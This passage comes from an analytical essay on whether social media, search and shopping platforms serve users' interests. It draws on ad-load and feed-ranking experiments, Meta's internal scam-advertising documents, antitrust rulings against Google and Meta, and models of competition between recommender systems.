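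| | Old feed, 90% stay | Better feed, 91% stay | Better feed, 92% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per month | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Average months before leaving | 10 | 11.1 | 12.5 |
| Total hours per user | 100 | 100 | 112.5 |
| Hours in the first three months | 27.1 | 24.6 | 24.9 |

If retention reaches 92%, the better feed earns 12.5% more in the long run. But its running total is still 8% behind the old feed's after three months and does not overtake it until the fourteenth month. A company that judged the two feeds by total viewing time after three months would keep the worse one.

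Ordinary discounting of future income makes little difference. If the company values income a month from now 1% less than income today, retention has to reach 91.1% instead of 91%. Measurement is the bigger problem, because retention may not have risen by the time the company checks. People notice at once that a video is dull, but they can take months to decide that an app is no longer worth opening. Once monthly retention had risen from 90% to 91%, a test with about 15,000 users in each group would usually be enough to distinguish the rise from chance, and large platforms can easily run tests of that size.

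Companies can deal with this by running longer tests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that large platforms already keep holdout groups, users who receive none of the changes being tested, to measure the long-term combined effect of many experiments. A company that has such a group and still decides based on the first few weeks of results is choosing to ignore long-term evidence it could have.

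### Showing fewer advertisements

Advertisements provide the best evidence on this trade-off, because a company can change how many it shows without changing anything else. LinkedIn engineers Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) call engagement and revenue "two critical, yet often conflicting objectives" in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*.

At Google, showing fewer advertisements turned out to be good for business. People who keep seeing poor advertisements above their search results learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Suppose a page has 10 advertisements and users click on 2% of them, which gives 0.2 clicks per page. If Google adds two more, the clicks rise to 0.24 at first. But if users gradually learn to click on only 1.6%, the number falls to 0.19, and Google ends up with more advertisements and fewer clicks. (These numbers are invented.)

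An ordinary test of a change to advertisements mixes its immediate effect on clicks with the effect of what users learn over time. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the two. Some users saw a changed set of advertisements, typically for about three months, while others saw the usual ones. Google then showed both groups the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned during the test. To track the learning as it happened, Google also showed the changed advertisements to a new random sample of users each day and compared them with users who had been seeing those advertisements for weeks.

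The quality of the advertisements predicted how willing people became to click on them. In 2011 Google changed its search auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each advertisement. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and two colleagues, who all worked on Google's search advertising, say the cut was good for both users and the business. Their summary gives no revenue figures, but Google had little reason to make such a large cut and keep it if it was losing money.

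Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran a longer experiment between June 2014 and April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses data on almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned some of them to three, four or six breaks an hour, averaging one, one and a half or two advertisements each, and kept them in the same group for 21 months. Listeners heard fewer advertisements than these schedules imply, partly because Pandora could not always sell the space and partly because the experiment covered only its mobile app.

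In the table, listening and the total number of advertisements are relative to the control group, which is set at 100. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Group | Advertisements per hour | Listening in the final month | Total advertisements heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest advertisements | 2.7 | 101.8 | 77 |
| Usual number | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Most advertisements | 5.0 | 97.1 | 134 |

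One more advertisement per hour reduced listening on Pandora by about 2.1%. Only about 18% of the drop came from people listening for less time on the days they used it. The rest was split roughly evenly between people listening on fewer days and people not listening at all in the final month.

The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. After a month or two, a 10% increase in advertising appeared to cut listening by about 0.2%. By the end the drop was 0.7%, so a short test would have understated the loss by a factor of about three.

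Even the full effect was small. The group given the most advertisements listened 3% less but still heard about a third more of them in total. Some listeners also paid Pandora $4.99 a month to avoid the advertisements. Whether more advertising would have raised Pandora's profits depends on what advertisers would have paid for the extra space. The researchers had agreed with Pandora not to discuss what the results implied for its policy.

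Better knowledge of listeners does not necessarily lead to fewer unwanted advertisements, because a platform that can tell who would pay to avoid advertisements has a reason to play those people more of them. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025), in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, used a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million people to work out how many advertisements each listener should hear. They found that moving advertisements from some listeners to others could raise subscription profits without reducing advertising profits, though it might leave listeners worse off.

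### A recent test on Facebook

Google's experiments and Pandora's first one ended at least ten years ago, and neither company was testing a social media feed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, ran a recent experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. At the start, about one item in eight in their feeds was an advertisement. The extension hid most of the advertisements for some participants. For others, it replaced their advertisements with the same number that Facebook had chosen for someone else.

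Hiding 82% of the advertisements increased the time people spent on Facebook by only 6% over six weeks. The effect on overall engagement was still small after nineteen weeks. If Facebook made the same cut for everyone, with the same result, users would see about 81% fewer advertisements even after the increase in time. Advertisers would have to pay more than five times as much for each advertisement to keep Facebook's advertising revenue the same.

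Worse targeting had a larger effect. People clicked less on advertisements meant for others, and in the longer run they spent 13% less time on Facebook. If that figure is right, the need to keep people on the site gives Facebook a strong reason to match advertisements to users and a much weaker reason to show fewer of them. The study covered only desktop browsers, and by nineteen weeks many participants had dropped out, though at similar rates in every group. Neither change affected how much people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, so the drop in time is not clear evidence that they valued the site less.

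Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also used their results to simulate a Facebook funded by subscriptions. It earned about the same profit as the real one but left users worse off, because people are much more sensitive to monetary prices than to advertisements. When the simulation offered a choice, about 17% of users paid for a version without advertisements. The researchers conclude that the dominance of advertising does not appear to reflect exploitation of consumers. Because the simulation holds the quality of posts constant, it addresses objections to the advertisements themselves but not Cooper and Arnao's main complaint, that advertising makes the choice of posts worse.

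Google's gain from showing fewer advertisements is consistent with the Facebook result. People who see too many poor advertisements on search pages learn to stop clicking, and Google earns its money from clicks. On Facebook, people mostly tolerate the advertisements and stay. A company that already shows the most profitable number of advertisements also has nothing to gain from a further cut, even if its users want one.

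### Changing what the feed recommends

The best-known test of removing recommendations took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election campaign. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranking. About 40,000 people volunteered after seeing invitations in their feeds, according to *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

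People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active. By the retention rule, such a change would pay for itself only if departures fell by the same percentage as time. If time fell by 20%, a platform that loses 10% of its users each month would have to lose only 8%. A chronological feed seems unlikely to achieve that. In the Twitter audit, people wanted about as many of the newest posts as of the ranked ones, so the newest posts offered no large gain in satisfaction that would keep people on the platform.

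The trial shows that Meta gains a lot of viewing time from ranking, but not what it would lose by ranking posts according to what users want, because a chronological feed is based on neither their wishes nor their habits. Users with the chronological feed saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

Facebook tested a more selective change in 2021, in a study of videos with borderline nudity, which its rules allowed. Its researchers were worried about a feedback loop in which someone watches a few of these videos out of curiosity, the system recommends more, and the person's interest grows with exposure. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, found in simulations that this loop could occur even when such items made up only 0.1% of everything available.

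In the experiment, Facebook identified users for whom these videos made up more than a quarter of what they had seen over a week. For about 37,000 of them, it multiplied the ranking score of every such video by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the normal ranking. Over three weeks, the treated users saw less and less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) give the increase as 2%, without the "up to", in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a summary for Facebook's research site.

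A ranking system designed only to increase engagement had apparently been showing these people more borderline videos than was best for engagement. Showing fewer did not reduce interactions on Facebook, although three weeks is too short to show whether people stayed longer. The researchers also did not ask users whether they preferred the new feed. More interactions are weak evidence that users preferred it, for the same reasons that engagement is weak evidence elsewhere.

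The survey-trained rankings at Kuaishou and Meta also improved users' feedback without reducing return visits, so better matching does not always hurt the company. But companies have little reason to launch a change that makes users happier and loses money, or to publish a paper about it. The known successes therefore probably overstate how often users' and companies' interests agree.

### Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

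Scams make the conflict easier to see, because Meta already knows that users do not want to lose money to fraudulent advertisers. It still has to work out which advertisers are dishonest, and then decide how much revenue it will give up to remove them.

Reuters began publishing details from Meta's internal documents on scam advertising in November 2025, in articles reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and prohibited medical products. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

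Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a "selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. A Meta representative later said that "real scams" might have brought in 3–4% of revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader. That would still be between $5 billion and $7 billion.

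According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Some caution is reasonable, since a wrong ban can ruin an honest business. But the threshold also reflects a judgement about how much worse a wrong ban is than a missed fraudster. If the only options were to ban an advertiser or do nothing, a 95% threshold would make sense for a company that considered wrongly banning one business as bad as missing 19 fraudsters. A company that considered it only four times as bad as missing one would ban advertisers at 80%. Better detection would reduce the number of doubtful cases, but Meta would still have to decide what to do with the rest.

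As a third option, Meta charged suspected fraudsters below the threshold more to win an auction, which it called a penalty bid. Fewer of their advertisements would appear, but Meta would earn more from each one that did. Stone said the purpose was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. The penalty seems to have helped users at some cost to Meta, but it left advertisers whom Meta considered likely scammers on the platform.

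People who clicked on a scam advertisement were likely to see more of them, because the personalization system counted the click as a sign of interest. The party host in the potato-chip example made the same mistake, but with less serious consequences.

### The limit on lost revenue

According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions in the first half of that year that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. The limit also covered honest advertisements that the team blocked by mistake. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager in charge had written to staff that "we have specific revenue guardrails".

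Meta could remove far more scam revenue than it lost, because another advertiser usually takes the place of a removed advertisement. In the earlier auction example, the winning advertisement was worth 16 cents and the runner-up 10 cents. If the winner turned out to be a scam, removing it would cost the platform about 6 cents, not 16. Comparing the 0.15% with the 10% therefore does not show that Meta was willing to remove only about one prohibited advertisement in 67. Meta planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

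Those targets were modest compared with what Meta had already achieved with its Chinese advertisers, who brought in more than $18 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from prohibited advertisements. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped other measures that had worked in internal tests, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. When staff later asked whether Meta would punish large Chinese partners whose accounts had run many of the prohibited advertisements, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

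Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide, including in China. Even so, the episode is strong evidence that Meta could have done better, because the company had methods that halved the problem within months and stopped using some of them. It does not prove that Meta stopped only because of revenue, since the company also said it wanted to concentrate on the most serious harms.

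Checking the identity of every advertiser would have been a more general remedy. Reuters reports that Meta thought it could introduce such checks in any country in less than six weeks. Meta estimated that they would cost about $2 billion, and that it could also lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue if some advertisers remained unverified. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the maximum loss would be nearly $8 billion. Meta decided to require universal verification only where the law did.

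Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit there, and Meta complied. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports that scam advertisements for investments fell by 96%, but it had also introduced its own detection system and other measures. Meta's system showed the blocked advertisements to more people in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue.

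In these documents, Meta mostly compares lost revenue with possible fines and includes little about users who might leave. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion, while the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. In 2022, staff concentrated on scams that impersonated celebrities and well-known brands, partly because these could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce engagement and revenue.

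### What Meta has changed since

Meta says its enforcement has improved. Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising that year. The fall in reports is an imperfect measure, since people may stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages (not advertisements).

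The company has also moved towards the verification it had resisted. Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The share had been 55% in 2024. Asked why the target was not 100%, Meta told The Record that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". It says the remaining 10% will come from low-risk businesses, such as local ice cream shops. If Meta reaches the target, it could evidently afford the expected loss of revenue, although pressure from regulators and the press may have made refusing more expensive.

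Several lawsuits now depend on whether Meta is unable or unwilling to stop the scams. On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first American state to sue over them, after a similar case by Santa Clara County in California. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta kept running the advertisements because they brought in so much money. Kitson (2026), in *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, describes a class action in which three users go further and allege that Meta actively helped to create and target fraudulent cryptocurrency advertisements. These are allegations, not findings by a court.

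In another case, Meta argues that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). Facebook users told an appeals court in July that Meta "has the capacity" to keep scammers off the platform (MediaPost, *Facebook Users To Court*, 2026). No company could stop every scam, but the China episode suggests that Meta could have stopped many more than it did.

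### How much better matching a company can afford

A platform's interests match its users' when the things people dislike also make them click less, visit less often or leave. Poor search advertisements, badly targeted Facebook advertisements and too many borderline videos all seem to have such effects. In these cases, a company that measures the effects for long enough can serve its users better and earn at least as much.

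But better retention can offset only a limited cut in time spent, because people also leave for reasons that no feed could change. Suppose 10% of users leave each month, and the feed causes a fifth of those departures. Even a perfect feed could reduce the monthly loss only to 8%, which would offset at most a 20% cut in time spent. In this simple model, the largest cut that retention can offset equals the share of departures that the feed causes.

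This matters most for the time people regret spending. Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. A platform that helped its users avoid all of that time, and earned the same from each remaining hour, would break even only if departures fell by 31%. But people with a strong habit are among the least likely to leave, so there may be few departures to prevent.

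Scams separate the platform's interests from its users' in a different way, because the harm is concentrated. One advertisement can cost a few people their savings while millions scroll past it. Even if every victim left Facebook for good, its retention rate would barely change.

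## Whether competition punishes a platform that serves users badly

People are more likely to leave a platform that treats them badly if they have somewhere better to go. American judges have examined whether users have such alternatives to Google's search engine and to Facebook and Instagram, and they reached opposite conclusions. A third case, about Amazon's shop, has not yet gone to trial.

### Search

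Google's rise is a good example of competition working as it should. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, recalls that people in the late 1990s could choose between AltaVista, HotBot, Lycos and many other search engines. Google had a cleaner page and better results, and users moved to it. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in its cases against Google, but he gives the company full credit for this early success.

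In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had a monopoly in general search and had kept it illegally. The evidence included an internal study that found Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue, according to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. Google also admitted that it changes the product without worrying that users might go elsewhere. The judge called this "something only a firm with monopoly power" could do.

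Google expected that it could make its search results worse without losing revenue, but its internal study does not establish that it deliberately did so. A monopoly still has some reasons to treat users well. Google already dominated search when it halved its mobile advertisements, which it did because users who ignore poor advertisements cost it money even if they never try another search engine. The internal study concerns a different problem, where people get worse results but keep searching and clicking. A company with strong rivals would lose some of those people.

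Another judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google also had an illegal monopoly in tools for digital advertising. In September 2026 she declined to break up that business, and Vaheesan complains that both judges left Google with its "competitive weapons". Both sides have appealed in the search case. In its appeal, Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

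### Shopping

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, sued Amazon in September 2023 together with 17 states. No court has yet decided whether the FTC's allegations are true. The trial had not yet started in September 2026, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

The FTC alleges that Amazon knowingly filled its search results with irrelevant advertisements. The FTC uses the term "defect" for an advertisement with little or no connection to the shopper's search. In one example from the complaint, reported by Marketing Dive, an advertisement for "Buck urine" appeared in a space meant for water bottles. The FTC alleges that Jeff Bezos, who then ran Amazon, told executives at a key meeting to accept more defects so that Amazon could show more advertisements. Senior executives allegedly agreed that "we'd be crazy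 not to" show more. According to the complaint, as quoted in Fortune (2023), Amazon made more from advertising than it lost by making shopping worse.

Amazon disputes the claim that its leaders directed employees to accept more defects. The quotations come from the FTC, which chose them to support its case.

The complaint alleges that Amazon added a "cost of defect" to its advertising auction to improve revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an irrelevant advertisement earns Amazon 10 cents each time it appears but loses it 4 cents because some shoppers give up and buy nothing. Shoppers lose 15 cents' worth of time and better purchases. Even if the auction counts the full 4 cents against the advertisement, Amazon still gains 6 cents by showing it, so the advertisement runs. The auction would reject it only if Amazon's loss rose above 10 cents, which could happen if annoyed shoppers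 had a rival shop they liked nearly as much.

In this example, competition improves the results without anyone learning anything new about shoppers, because Amazon already knows that the advertisement is irrelevant. If the FTC proves its account, the case will be one of the clearest known examples of a choice shortfall. The FTC would have to prove separately that Amazon faces too little competition, because shops with many rivals also annoy customers when doing so is profitable, and the revenue comparison in the complaint could hold for them too.

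According to 404 Media, the complaint also claims that the advertisements push shoppers towards more expensive products. A court would have to weigh that against what Amazon might do without the advertisements. Yu's estimates suggest that shoppers could be worse off without sponsored products if Amazon then set a new commission in its own interest.

### The ruling for Meta

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, arguing that the company had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to protect a monopoly. After a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The law required the FTC to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, so he did not decide whether it had one when it bought the two companies.

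Judge Boasberg's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, depended on which apps compete with each other. The FTC proposed a market for keeping up with friends and family, made up of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta wanted to add at least TikTok and YouTube.

Courts usually settle such disputes by imagining a single company that owns every product in the proposed market. If it could profit by raising prices about 5% above the competitive level, the market is complete. If too many customers would switch to another product, that product belongs in the market too. Facebook and Instagram are free, so Boasberg asked whether their owner could profit by making them about 5% worse, for instance by adding advertisements.

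Nobody had measured that directly, so he relied on evidence about where people go when an app becomes unavailable or costly to use.

| Event | What people did |
|---|---|
| YouTube went down for 90 minutes in 2018 | They spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| India banned TikTok in 2020 | After nine months they spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram |
| Meta's apps went down for several hours in 2021 | TikTok gained the most use, followed by YouTube |
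| TikTok went offline in the US for about half a day in January 2025 | They spent 58–72% more time on Instagram and 10–12% more on Facebook |

The increases in India were not part of a worldwide trend. In a comparison group built from similar countries, time on Facebook did not change over the same period and time on Instagram rose by only about 25%.

Boasberg gave the most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List tracked 6,000 people's phones and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid cut their use by about two-thirds. People might divide freed time among other apps in their usual proportions, so List divided each app's share of the freed time by its usual share. A score above 1 means that people turned to the app more than usual when they were avoiding Facebook or Instagram. TikTok scored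 2.7 for both. YouTube scored 2.1 for Facebook and 2.5 for Instagram, and Snapchat, which the FTC accepted as a rival, scored slightly lower than either app.

Meta has about 30% of the time people spend in this market when TikTok and YouTube are included. Even without YouTube, the FTC's expert put Meta's share at 54%, and courts have rarely found a monopoly when a company's share was below about 70%.

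The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Boasberg acknowledges. People who open TikTok when Instagram is down might still put up with a slightly worse Instagram. The FTC also warned of the Cellophane fallacy. A monopolist raises its price until customers begin to look elsewhere, so by the time anyone measures switching, even poor substitutes look like close competitors. Boasberg replied that outages avoid this problem because they remove an app altogether. He also doubted that advertisements had made Meta's apps bad enough to distort the results. Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent only 7% more time there, whereas Meta estimated that those who had downloaded TikTok spent 17–26% less. This is a good answer to a complaint about the number of advertisements, but it doesn't address whether the choice of posts had made the apps worse.

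Still, the ruling is the strongest evidence against the simple monopoly argument, that unhappy users have nowhere else to go. Young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread, and Meta expected TikTok's growth to cost it $3 billion in advertising revenue. Meta responded with Reels, which cost about $4 billion in 2024 alone and at first carried fewer advertisements than the rest of its apps. It would have had no reason to do this if it could safely ignore the alternatives its users had.

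But Meta reacted because people were spending less time on its apps, and it copied the product that was drawing them away. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and YouTube's Shorts are "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". Boasberg chose time spent as the best single measure of market share, partly because it determines how many advertisements a company can show. This fits Cooper and Arnao's reply about TikTok. Competition of this kind punishes an app for being less absorbing than its rivals, and for causing regret only if regret makes people spend less time there.

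The FTC has appealed. The US Chamber of Commerce and others have told the appeals court that the agency misdescribes competition and consumer behaviour in social media, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the agency was still pressing to revive the case in October.

### What the judge said about quality

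The FTC also argued that Meta had shown its power by making its apps worse, but Boasberg found that they had improved. He thought it impossible to believe that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago, which lacked many of today's features. He left open the possibility that more competition would have made the apps better still. That would be hard to prove, because nobody can observe the apps Meta would have built in a different market.

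He accepted that users dislike advertisements and that Meta has shown more of them over time, but he also found that they had become more relevant. He reasoned that Meta was probably already showing as many advertisements as users would tolerate, so it could profitably add more only once each one had become less annoying. An internal document confirms that Meta's policy was to increase the ad load only when quality was rising.

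For Boasberg, this means that the total annoyance to users may have stayed the same, which is no sign of a monopoly. It also means that users may gain little from better matching. Suppose ten advertisements each cause a user one unit of annoyance, and better targeting cuts that to 0.8. The user would be better off if the company still showed ten. If it shows twelve or thirteen instead, the total annoyance is about the same as before, and the whole improvement has gone into more advertising.

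Meta also adjusts the ad load for each person. It predicts how much a user would cut back in response to more advertisements, and shows more to those who would cut back less. Someone who would readily spend the evening on TikTok therefore sees fewer advertisements than someone who would stay regardless. Boasberg compares such practices to a cinema's student discounts, a kind of pricing that many businesses use without having a monopoly. This seems right as a matter of law, but competition still mainly protects users who would switch to a rival.

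The protection may not help Meta much. Meta estimated that removing 80% of the advertisements teenagers see would increase their use of Facebook by only 3%. If people barely change their habits when they see far fewer advertisements, a rival with fewer advertisements will not attract many of them.

What users said and what they did differed most clearly over friends' posts. In surveys, users say they want to see more of them, but when Facebook showed some people 20% more and others 20% less, the time either group spent barely changed. On Instagram, however, people who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than a control group without it. Boasberg concluded that Meta was "giving its customers what they want".

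The first experiment does not support him as well as he suggests. Showing people 20% more posts from friends gave them something they had asked for without reducing viewing time. On that evidence, Meta could have granted the request with almost no loss. A better explanation for why it did not go further is that people now post much less. Instagram's staff wrote that they were running out of posts from friends and family to show. Neither a better algorithm nor a different decision by Meta would bring those posts back.

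In the Reels experiment, people with Reels opened Instagram over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. In the two-selves model, these are signs that Reels gave people something they valued on reflection. But people with Reels also spent 48% more time on Instagram, so each visit was roughly a third longer. Most of the extra time therefore came from longer visits, which are an ambiguous sign in that model.

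### When competition would align a platform with its users

These cases leave open how well competition could work under better conditions. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) shows that competition does not guarantee the best result even in a market without many of the usual problems. In its model, two platforms that sell no advertisements compete only for the number of users. The platforms can observe how much each user benefits from a recommendation, and users choose whichever platform will serve them better.

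Each platform uses a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly recommends one of several options and uses the results to choose later recommendations. The quality of the service therefore depends on both the algorithm and how many people supply it with data.

If there is only one user, neither platform has a data advantage, so the user picks the better algorithm and competition forces both platforms to offer the best one available. With many users, a large platform can make up for a worse algorithm with more data.

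Suppose the best algorithm gives each user a value of 10 when 100 people use it, but only 6 when one person does. An established platform has all 100 users and a mediocre algorithm that gives each of them 7. A new rival offers the best algorithm. If everyone moved, everyone would get 10. But the first person to move alone would get 6 instead of 7, so nobody moves. (The numbers are invented.)

The established platform can't become as bad as it likes, because if its value fell below 6, even a single user would do better with the rival. Write R(n) for the most that a user could get from any algorithm with data from n people. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when platforms keep their data to themselves,

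R(1) ≤ value to each user ≤ R(N)

where N is the total number of users. Every value in this range can occur in some stable outcome, including the two ends. Competition guarantees users only what they could get if they were the platform's sole user. The more that other people's data improves recommendations, the further this is from the best they could have.

One possible remedy is to force platforms to share their data, and Judge Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals. In the model, sharing removes the large platform's advantage, but a recommender still has to try unproven options to find out which are good. The user who is shown an unproven option bears the risk, while everyone benefits from the result.

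Suppose that testing a new kind of video lowers one user's expected enjoyment by 2, and that the result is worth 0.5 to each of ten users. The test is worth doing because the total benefit of 5 exceeds the loss of 2. But if two platforms share data, a user can get the same 0.5 from the other platform's tests without going through any tests themselves. A platform that does the amount of testing that is best for everyone therefore loses users to one that tests less. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, in some cases of this kind, every outcome in which both platforms use the same algorithm is worse than the best possible outcome.

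In both versions, a platform fails its users because each of them chooses independently, not because it is greedy or doesn't know what they like. This adds to Cooper and Arnao's account of lock-in, because it can happen without advertising and even if no one wants to be where their friends are.

The model fits social media badly because it assumes that each user chooses a single platform and stays with it. In the model, no rival can enter once one platform has everybody. But as Boasberg notes, many people use Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. TikTok could collect data from people's spare minutes without first persuading anyone to give up Instagram. It reached more than 170 million Americans a month within seven years of arriving in the United States. The model fits search better, since most people have little reason to put the same question to two search engines.

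Unlike the platforms in the model, real platforms also cannot observe the value users receive. If users judge a platform by how absorbing it is, competition will push every platform to become more absorbing, no matter how well the data is shared.

### People who use an app and wish nobody did

The experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues on collective traps shows another way users can end up worse off when each chooses alone. The researchers first asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked about a deactivation that would include the other students. The table gives active users' average answers, with the present situation set at zero.

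| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | $0 | $0 |
| Only this student leaves | −$59 | −$47 |
| Everyone leaves, including this student | +$28 | +$10 |

Much of the apparent value of TikTok and Instagram comes from users' wish not to be left out. The usual measure of an app's value is how much people would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By that measure, four weeks of TikTok is worth $59 to the average student who uses it, and a company could quote the figure as evidence that people love the app. But the same students would pay $28 for everyone to be without it. Giving up TikTok is therefore $87 worse for them when everyone else stays than when everyone leaves. For Instagram, the difference is $57.

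The respondents were students, who probably care more than most people about what their friends are watching. The $28 and $10 figures are also less certain than the others, because it is harder to imagine everyone deactivating their accounts than to imagine deactivating one's own. The result is still a serious problem for Zuckerberg's argument that people will not keep using something that makes them unhappy, since a student can be right to stay on the app when everyone else does and still be worse off than if the app did not exist.

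This conflicts less with the Meta ruling than it may seem to, because List's participants could keep their Instagram accounts, answer their messages and spend the rest of their time elsewhere. Platforms can compete fiercely for people's time even when hardly anyone closes an account. An app that annoys its users may lose half an hour a day of their time to a rival and still keep nearly all of them.

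A better rival would also have trouble freeing people from the trap. To persuade the average student to give up TikTok on their own, it would have to be worth $59 more than whatever they would otherwise do with the time. If the new app became popular, missing out on it could become just as unpleasant. India's ban removed TikTok for everyone at once, which no individual user could do, and Indians then spent far more time on Instagram. The ban left the other apps in place, so it is a poor test of what people would do without any of them, but it shows how easily one absorbing app can replace another.

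### AI assistants as rivals

AI assistants such as ChatGPT may be a more serious challenge to Google than any search engine has been. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in May 2025 that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in April, which he attributed to people using AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both claims could be true, but they are about the number of searches, not whether people got better answers.

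An assistant has two advantages over a feed. Users tell it in words what they want, so it has less need to guess from their behaviour. It is also useful to someone whose friends have never tried it, so a better assistant can win users one at a time without having to overcome a collective trap. But an assistant's memory may still discourage users from switching. One that remembers a user's work, health and tastes gives better answers than a new one that has to learn them from scratch. The large platform has a similar advantage in the model with separate data.

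The old conflict has already reappeared in AI assistants. In January 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that it would test advertisements in the United States for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to keep advertisements separate from answers, not to let them influence what ChatGPT says, and not to optimize for time spent. The following month its competitor Anthropic said its assistant, Claude, would remain free of advertisements. Users who object to advertisements in an assistant therefore have an alternative, at least if they can do without the free version or the memory they have built up.

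OpenAI's promise addresses the less visible of two risks. A labelled advertisement below an answer takes some of the user's attention, as it would on a search page, but users can see when there are too many. Commercial influence on the answer would be much harder to detect. Someone who asks for a good pair of running shoes and receives a single recommendation is like the shopper who looks only at the prominent product. If the shoes are a mediocre match but earn the platform a lot of money, the user may never find out, and so would have no reason to switch to a competitor.

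Outsiders could test the promise by asking versions with and without advertisements the same questions and comparing the answers. They would need to repeat the test over time, because a company can add advertisements later. Meta typically introduces a new feature with few advertisements and adds more once people are used to it. The ad load on Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022.

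## Whether the controls platforms offer work and get used

People who stay on a platform can still try to change what it shows them, and YouTube, TikTok and Instagram all have buttons or settings for this. But the platform may not offer the control people need, people may not find it, it may have little effect on what they see, or it may change the feed without making them any happier.

Researchers have most often studied whether a button changes recommendations, because they can check this without the platform's help. They know much less about user satisfaction. The small trials in which people felt more in control of their recommendations, such as those of Compass and CTRL-Rec, tested the researchers' own software rather than the platforms' controls.

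### Two audits of YouTube

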